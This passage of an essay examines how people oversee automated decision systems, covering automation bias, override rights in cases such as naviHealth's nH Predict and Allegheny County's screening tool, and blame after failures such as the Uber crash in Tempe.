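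If the system recommends refusing a claim because the damage happened on 3 March and the policy began on 10 March, the reviewer can look up both dates in a few seconds. If the plumber's invoice dates the damage to 13 March, she has found the error. If the explanation is instead that the claim scores 0.83 for similarity to past fraud, she has nothing to look up. To choose between explanations, the insurer can ask which document a reviewer would open to prove each one wrong. If there is none, the explanation will mostly affect how confident she feels.

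In a study by Kraft and colleagues, sleep specialists rated the AI 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness with explanations and 7.4 without. Sessions with explanations took about twice as long. When specialists used the AI to review their own work, explanations also brought their marks closer to the hospital's records, but the AI had been trained on the same kind of records.

On average, the specialists did no better with the AI's help when their work was scored against their own consensus. They found more real arousals but also accepted more false ones, and they seldom deleted a mark. They added more marks when the AI's output came with explanations. The explanations may have improved their judgement or only led them to adopt the AI's standard. An insurer that scores its reviewers against the provider's answers would have the same difficulty telling these apart.

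A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. In one version of the meal experiment, the AI showed its confidence whenever it was unsure, but people did no better than with the explanation alone. A high score on a wrong answer also does harm, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

The insurer can check the AI's confidence scores on claims with known answers. If 200 claims have a score of about 95 per cent, roughly 10 of the recommendations should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the scores are much too high, and the insurer should hide them from reviewers until the provider corrects them. Reliable scores are probably most useful for ordering the queue so that reviewers spend more time on the least certain claims.

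### Prompts that question the overseer

Some researchers want the software to challenge the overseer's judgment or its own output. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "reflection machines", programs that prompt a person with questions about a recommendation instead of giving an answer. One might prompt a doctor to consider why the system suggested this diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms and what is unusual about the patient. They argue that people are less likely to defer to such a program than to a second recommendation, because it only poses questions.

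Their other proposal uses "defeaters", facts that count against a recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, such as a notice that the system could not read two of the customer's five receipts. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as a weather record confirming the storm that the system assumed had not happened. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias, because they show the overseer the contrary evidence.

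*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that even forcing designs explain only the machine's decision, and proposes building support around the hypotheses a person is considering. For a claim, the screen might show the evidence for paying and for refusing, and leave the conclusion to the reviewer.

The case for reflection machines and defeaters rests mostly on argument. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research suggesting that reflection prompts can strengthen critical thinking, but they offer no figures on how many machine errors either tool helps people catch. They also accept that the prompts don't suit decisions people must make in seconds, that answering them can become routine, and that too many defeaters can overload people or lead them to ignore the warnings.

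At the insurer, a prompt that takes 30 seconds to answer and appears on all 105 claims in a day's work would use 52 minutes, an eighth of the reviewer's checking time. By the second week she would probably have a stock answer. If a warning appeared only on the 40 claims a day with handwritten receipts, three of which have wrong recommendations, she would see about 12 false alarms for each real error, which is easier to tolerate than the fraud alarm's 28. A warning that identified the receipt the system had trouble reading would also be quick to check.

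### What the overseer needs to know about the system

A reviewer who did not build the system depends on the provider and her employer to explain it. Model architecture is of little use to her. A page or two on the following would help her decide where to look:

- **Purpose.** She needs to know what the system does and does not decide. If it estimates whether the policy covers a loss but does not check the amount, she has to check the amount herself.
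- **Known types of failure.** "The system may make mistakes" is no help. "It sometimes reads a 7 as a 1 on handwritten receipts" gives her something to check.
- **Error rates by group.** The brief should break these down by type of claim and by group of customer, because an average can hide a group that the system treats badly.
- **Missing data.** If the system never receives phone notes or photographs, she may hold evidence that it did not take into account.
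- **Recent changes.** She needs to know the date of each update, what changed and which old problems it may have fixed or replaced.

How much evidence a reviewer should need before overriding the AI can depend on its error rate for that type of claim. Three of the recommendations on 40 handwritten claims are wrong, a rate of 7.5 per cent, compared with five of the other 360, or 1.4 per cent. That is about 12 right recommendations for every wrong one in the first group and 71 in the second. If mistakes do equal harm in both groups, a reviewer should require almost six times as much evidence to override a recommendation in the second. A reviewer who knows only the 2 per cent average will override too rarely on handwritten claims and too often on the rest.

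Updates matter even when overall accuracy stays the same. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* models an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time before and after a change, but fails on different types of case afterwards. What people had learned about its earlier errors then becomes less useful. The reviewer could keep double-checking handwritten receipts for months after an update has moved the errors to scanned ones.

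The wording of a brief about the AI's accuracy may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a flawed AI. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song found no such difference, but giving the error rate in the brief has no disadvantage.

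### What overseers ask for

In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, people tried to check every answer, partly because the material looked like ordinary exams. One participant thought more information about the system would have made it easier to switch from marking to overseeing.

The groups then designed their own screens on paper. Two left out the accept-or-reject decision on each answer and kept a single button to finish the task. One separated finding errors from fixing them, to keep people from slipping back into marking. All four sorted or grouped the answers to bring important ones forward, such as those of students just below the pass mark. One participant wanted to start "where they need me most", with the answers the AI was least confident about.

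Removing the accept button might suit an exam, where a tutor can check a sample of the answers, but not a process in which a person has to decide every case. The insurer could remove the button for payments it doesn't check individually and still have a person decide each refusal.

Participants also wanted to see what difference their work made. Faas and colleagues suggest showing how many AI errors an overseer has found or how many students passed because of her. The second figure fits some participants' wish to help students. One felt guilty about taking points away, and another enjoyed the task more because of the aim of saving students from failing unfairly. Showing only that figure would encourage this motive, but it could also make overseers reluctant to lower marks that are too high. The claims reviewer already leans towards customers with untidy paperwork, so her screen should count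 wrongful payments as well as wrongful refusals.

Two groups wanted to swap odd answers with other overseers, and one invented a "Board of Shame" for them. A shared board of strange recommendations could be an inexpensive way for the insurer to notice that three people have each seen the same fault once. Some participants also wanted a friendlier AI, such as a penguin that danced at good answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI may increase bias. Nobody has tested whether any of these paper designs helps overseers catch more errors.

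### Training on real failures

General warnings help a little. Vicente and Matute found in their second experiment that a general message about AI errors and biases made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In their third, people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. The 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan also left them open to faulty advice.

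Practice on actual failures is more promising, though the evidence is thin. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced the aid failing during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was small, and more checking does not always catch more errors.

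Reviewers can also learn what to look for by studying worked failures. The insurer could build a training set from 60 past claims, 15 of which the system got wrong. After each decision, the trainee would see the right answer and the line in the file that should have settled it. The set needs plenty of correct recommendations, including some that look odd, because people who see mostly failures may underrate the system, as happened in Nourani and colleagues' experiment. The trainer should also tell trainees that real errors are much rarer than one in four. Staff can add new failures to the set as they find them, and the insurer can use seeded errors to check whether the training had any effect.

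### Losing the skill to check

Training can't replace the reviewer's years of settling claims by hand, and she now does little of that work. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an experienced operator who only monitors a process may become an inexperienced one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

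The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

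This was an observational study, so it cannot show that the AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They might have grown used to its prompts and paid less attention without them, a habit that might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

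*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another possible loss, which it calls metacognitive offloading, in which a doctor hands over the reasoning to AI and also stops judging whether that reasoning is good enough. An overseer could then still be able to do the task when asked, but no longer notice when she should do it.

The usual remedy is regular work without the system. The World Economic Forum article compares this to pilots flying without autopilot and recommends that employers require it instead of leaving it to individuals, but it cites no trial showing that the practice preserves the ability to catch a machine's errors. The colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it does. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most employers would allow, but their detection rate fell.

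In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error when they later worked without it. Overseers who have picked up an AI's errors may just repeat them in unaided work if nobody tells them when they are wrong.

Having the reviewer work without the system for half a day a week still seems worth trying at the insurer, provided she gets the right answers afterwards. It would take a tenth of her time, so a team of five would need an extra half-time reviewer. She should work mainly on settled claims with known answers, so that customers are not exposed to mistakes the system would not have made. The insurer could also use the results to see whether her unaided accuracy is falling, which it needs to know anyway to judge whether she can correct the system. If she then compares her answers with the system's, she also practises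 reaching her own judgement before seeing the system's.

This would help reviewers keep a skill they already have. Someone who joins next year may never have settled a claim by hand. The insurer would have to give her the experience that earlier staff got from the job, probably by having her settle ordinary claims with an experienced colleague for several months before she checks any that the system has handled.

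## Giving overseers the power to overrule the system

A reviewer who has the time and skill to spot a wrong recommendation also needs the power to change it. An employer can grant that power in a policy and then take it away in practice by requiring a form for each override, setting targets that discourage overrides, or requiring approval from a supervisor who always refuses.

### When an override is usable

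The claims reviewer has permission to override and a button to do it with. Whether she can use them depends on the following:

- **A working control.** The override has to change what happens to the customer. If the refusal letter goes out anyway and a correction follows a week later, the button only records that she disagreed.
- **Time.** She needs long enough to find the evidence as well as to suspect that something is wrong.
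- **Similar paperwork either way.** Accepting a recommendation takes her one click and overriding it takes a ten-minute write-up. At 72 seconds a claim, one override uses up the time for eight other claims. The insurer could instead ask her to pick a reason from a short list and name the document that supports it, and ask for the same on a random sample of the claims she accepts.
- **No target that an override harms.** If her bonus depends on speed or on agreement with the system, she pays for each correction herself.
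- **An approver who sometimes agrees.** If a supervisor accepts one request in 20, a ten-minute write-up costs her 200 minutes for each override that takes effect. She will soon stop asking, and the lack of requests will look like satisfaction with the system.

The insurer can test the supervisor who approves overrides as well as the reviewer. It could mix 20 overrides that an expert has confirmed were right with ordinary requests and count how many of the 20 the supervisor turns down.

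Some staff lack even formal permission to overrule the system. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a large US nurses' union, 29 per cent of those who answered the question said they could not override an AI system's assessment. The union campaigns against such systems, and nurses who dislike them were probably more likely to reply, so the figure may not hold for nurses in general. It also relies on what nurses believed about their systems, and the other 71 per cent did not necessarily have an override they could use.

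### How naviHealth held staff to a prediction

naviHealth manages the care that patients receive after leaving hospital, on behalf of private insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in 2020. According to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, the business became Home & Community Care in 2024. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated it in a 2023 series that appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

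The company's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and gives a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or get to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

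Case managers ran the tool, collected the medical records and decided whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. Several former employees thought the tool was useful for judging what care a patient would need, but they complained that after UnitedHealth took over, managers treated the tool's date as a mandatory target.

Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the tool projected. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1 per cent. The company calculated the target across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay 101 days in total.

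That leaves very little room. One case manager told STAT about a caseload of 27 patients. If the tool predicted a 17-day stay for each, the 1 per cent target would allow fewer than five extra days on a total of 459, compared with about 14 under the old target. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, described a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. To allow those 16 days and stay within the target, a case manager would need 1,600 projected days, or about 94 patients with 17 days each, unless other patients left early.

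The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who quickly returned to hospital. On a plain reading, if a patient went back to hospital on day 3 of a projected 17, the case manager could use the remaining 14 days for another patient.

Former employees said supervisors questioned anyone who departed from the projected date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. They said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Managers also counted appeals for each case manager, and Lynch said a supervisor told her that hers were high.

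The case managers STAT interviewed said that most of their requests for more days were denied. When staff complained that one of the company's doctors kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A training document suggested how to respond if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. Staff could say that the tool had compared the patient with similar ones, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Much of the value of a human check comes from noticing such differences.

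Separate rules limited what front-line staff could approve before a patient entered rehabilitation. For example, they had to send requests from most permanent nursing-home residents to a doctor. A current and a former employee said the doctors almost always refused these. naviHealth disputed that but also said it did not know its denial rates. A company that does not know its denial rates cannot tell whether its approval step works. naviHealth lifted the restrictions in November 2023, saying an internal review had found that front-line staff could handle more of the cases.

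#### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth told STAT that it was false to say naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

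UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the staff it calls care coordinators may approve further care but may not deny it. It says that only its doctors issue denials, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help choose dates for reviewing a patient, but the schedule depends on their own clinical judgement.

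On this account, coordinators had formal permission to keep a patient in care past the predicted date, but they had to explain the extra days when the monthly figures arrived, so the target could discourage them from using that power. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, and the company does not deny it. The evidence of how harshly managers enforced it is weaker, because it comes mostly from a few former employees, nearly all anonymous.

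Better evidence may come from the lawsuit that patients' families filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. The central question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records since November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict, but not the tool's source code.

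The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a defence about the premiums customers paid (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). No court has decided whether the company broke its contracts.

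Accounts of the case often claim that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces this figure to the complaint, which says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

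### Why staff in Allegheny County rejected wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for its child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to score each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

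The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown staff some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores call workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

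They could probably do this because they had their own evidence. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. If a faulty query left a parent's record out of the tool's data, the worker could still find it. The county also didn't expect them to follow every score, since risk was only one thing they had to weigh.

naviHealth's case managers had plenty of independent evidence too, and many met their patients in person. Access to information therefore doesn't explain why their disagreement so often came to nothing. A more likely explanation is that naviHealth measured them on how closely patients' stays matched the prediction. The Allegheny result also suggests that an approval step need not make an override useless, provided the approver is open to persuasion.

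The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a score counted as right if it was what the tool would have shown without the fault. The workers' behaviour suggests they noticed when a score did not fit the case, but does not prove they made the best decision for the child.

In a later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of the county's decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 if they had simply followed the tool. In interviews, workers said they considered a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

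De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that the tool's introduction neither significantly reduced nor worsened such disparities. The two findings are compatible because one compares the workers' decisions with their own earlier ones, and the other compares them with those of the tool acting alone, which the county never tried. A smaller disparity also doesn't show that each override was correct.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed call workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers used context the tool did not have, but organisational pressures and incentives also affected how much they relied on it. Allegheny's staff had more room to disagree than naviHealth's, but they faced the same kind of pressure.

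### What a contract has to settle

Staff who cannot rely on a manager's goodwill may want their right to override the system in writing. Some legislators have proposed putting such a right into law, and a union can also bargain for one in a contract. In October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract, less than a month after signalling that they were ready to strike (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) describes the contract's AI protections as a first.

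How much such a clause protects nurses depends on its wording. The invented examples below show the difference between a general promise and a rule that a nurse could rely on during a shift.

| Point to settle | Vague wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | "AI supports clinical judgement." | "The nurse caring for the patient may override the system, and the change takes effect at once." |
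| Who decides a dispute | "Managers will consider concerns." | "A senior clinician with no budget target decides within an hour. Until then, the nurse's decision stands." |
| What discipline is barred | "No nurse will be disciplined for a good-faith override." | "No appraisal, pay decision or target may use a nurse's override rate or her agreement with the system." |
| What she must write down | "Overrides must be justified." | "The nurse gives a reason and the supporting evidence, in no more than two sentences." |

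The clause on discipline is the easiest to get wrong. By Lynch's account, naviHealth fired her over performance goals and late paperwork. A ban on discipline "for overriding" might not have helped her, because the employer could have said it was disciplining her for something else. A clause has to cover performance goals too if it is to protect someone in her position.

A dispute clause also has to specify what happens until the dispute is resolved. If the system's decision to discharge a patient stands in the meantime, winning the dispute after the patient has gone home achieves little. A joint committee of staff and managers can review patterns of disputes later, but it is too slow to decide individual cases.

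### The case against free overrides

Hospitals object that if every nurse can overrule a tool, patients with the same condition will receive different care and the hospital will lose much of the benefit of a tool that is usually right. This is a serious objection. The claims reviewer, for example, creates more errors than she removes when she overrides a system that is right 98 per cent of the time.

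Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates grew after courts introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In that case, following the scores more consistently might have been fairer.

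Banning overrides also has drawbacks. A hospital would have no way to correct the tool's mistakes at the bedside, and staff might quietly work around it, as Polish job-centre clerks did. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. A hospital that wants nurses to benefit from an accurate tool may therefore do better to let them adjust its output.

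A sensible compromise is to make an override easy in the direction where a mistake does less harm. At the insurer, the reviewer could overturn a refusal by herself, because the worst result is usually a needless payment. Overturning a payment is riskier. The system recommends paying about 310 claims a day, and if she wrongly overturns 5 per cent of them, about 15 honest customers are refused. A colleague should check her decisions to overturn payments before any refusals go out. If the colleague agrees with 10 per cent of her wrong overrides, only one or two of those customers are refused, and the checks take about four hours of the colleague's time.

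A hospital could let a nurse order closer monitoring as soon as she thinks a patient is sicker than the score suggests, but require a second clinician's agreement before anyone reduces monitoring. But if nurses on one ward raise every score, they may draw staff away from sicker patients on another. The hospital should let each override stand at the time and review the pattern of overrides afterwards.

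### Using override records without ranking staff

An override rate is a poor measure of whether a check works, but records of individual overrides can help find faults in the system. The claims reviewer makes about 488 overrides in 20 working days. On the earlier figures, about 73 of them involve handwritten receipts, and about half of those are justified, compared with roughly one in seven of the rest. An expert who rechecked 20 overrides from each group would expect to find about ten justified ones among the handwritten receipts and three among the rest. From that, the insurer could see where to press the provider for a fix and where its reviewer is too suspicious.

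The same records can make a good reviewer look disobedient. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers each catch 60 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of its correct recommendations. One checks only handwritten claims, where the system is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time, and overrides 9.1 per cent of recommendations. The other checks the remaining claims, where the system is wrong 1.4 per cent of the time, and overrides 5.8 per cent. A manager who ranked staff by agreement with the system would place the first reviewer below the second.

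Once staff know that managers rank them this way, they will stop recording some of their disagreements, and the insurer will lose the information it wanted. A few rules can prevent this:

1. **Sort the records by type of case and reason.** Analysts looking for faults rarely need to know who made each override, and the provider never does.
2. **Keep override counts out of appraisals, pay and shift allocation.** If a manager thinks someone is approving everything or overriding carelessly, an expert should re-decide a sample of that person's cases without seeing the original decisions. Any action should depend on the quality of those decisions.
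3. **Record the requests that approvers refuse.** Each month, an expert should recheck some of them. Without these records, an approver who always says no will make the system look almost perfect.
4. **Treat a successful appeal as information about the decision.** If the reviewer had wanted to pay a claim and a supervisor stopped her, the record should show that she was right.
5. **Tell staff in advance who can see the records and what they are for.** A promise that managers make only after the first dispute will not reassure anyone.
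6. **Do not count agreement as proof that the system is accurate.**

The last rule matters most when the system's predictions affect the outcomes used to judge it. If a tool predicts 17 days and staff work to end the stay on day 17, the prediction will look correct. If the company then adds that stay to its database, the tool will learn to predict 17 days for similar patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay is not a biological variable, because it also depends on factors such as family support and what a patient can afford. To find out whether 17 days was enough, naviHealth would have to look at what happened to patients afterwards, including how many went back to hospital.

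## Who is blamed when a supervised system fails

At her present pace, the claims reviewer lets through about three wrong recommendations a day, or 64 in 20 working days. Most of them pass unnoticed. If one leaves a family without a kitchen all winter and a newspaper asks what happened, the insurer can truthfully say that an experienced employee approved the refusal. The file has her name on it, but it doesn't record who chose the system or who decided that one person could check 400 claims a day.

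### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails. This can happen without anyone intending it. The system does the routine work and the operator takes over when something goes wrong, so the last visible mistake is usually the operator's.

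Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they judged it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

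Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explaining it by their mistakes alone. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and chose to keep the reactor running. They had also told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

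Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, which left the pilots without the usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The nose eventually rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then lowered the nose, the warning started again.

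Many news reports led with the pilots' loss of control and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this model, though not yet on this plane. Elish thinks certification rules encourage such accounts. Under these rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

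Blame can later move from the operator to the organisation. On 21 May 2026, almost 17 years after the Rio-Paris crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, a combined total of less than €2,000 per death. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had cleared both in 2023 because it found some errors but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Both companies said they would appeal the conviction, according to Newsday (2026).

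Operators are not always blamed when a system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the software. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. The claims reviewer fits the pattern fairly well, since the customer's documents were on her screen and she had a button to press.

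Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern and looked mainly at American news coverage, so her cases can't show how often operators take more blame than they deserve.

### The Tempe crash

Her article opens with a case that is harder to judge, because the operator did something plainly wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

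The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
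| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 1.5 | Changes to "bicycle", then back to "other", and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
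| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman, who was walking steadily across the road. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one.

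Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they programmed a one-second delay for the system to recheck the hazard or the operator to take over. The system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. By rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph if its brakes had reached the system's permitted maximum as soon as the system predicted the collision.

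Volvo's emergency braking was also off, because it deactivated whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems could not run together, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing this layer of protection without fully replacing it.

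#### What the operator and Uber each did

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

Her job was to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and intoxication and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She told the NTSB in an interview that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not been using either of her phones before the crash, but her phone records contradicted this.

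In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin treats her distraction as an example of how attention fails when people watch a largely reliable system. That is probably part of the explanation, and the NTSB also calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she put the phone in the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so boredom on that drive can't explain why it was there. Dozens of uneventful trips may have made keeping it there seem safe. She could see the road and brake, so she was responsible for looking away.

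Uber could have expected an operator to look away eventually. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A camera filmed the operators, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked the recordings. The company had given this operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

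The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This ranking is open to question because Uber's decisions made it likely that a mistake like the operator's would kill someone, even though her mistake came closest to the crash.

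#### Different legal outcomes

Within days of the crash, before the operator's phone use and the software's failures were fully known, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator could face charges. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. There was no trial, so no court weighed her conduct against Uber's.

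The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she deserved some of the blame. It seems unfair that she alone faced criminal punishment, when Uber had more ways to prevent the death and more time to think about them.

### What experiments find about blame

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes much like the one in Tempe. In each, a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

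People in an office setting also blame a human more when their teammate is an AI system rather than another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. In each, a two-member bank team had mishandled loan applications, and nothing suggested which member was at fault. Participants rated how responsible a human member was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were 7 to about 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system.

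This also happened when participants imagined themselves on the team. In the third experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 59 with an AI partner and 48 with a human one. This is probably because they saw the AI as less free to choose what it did. That belief accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Whether participants thought the AI had a mind made no significant difference.

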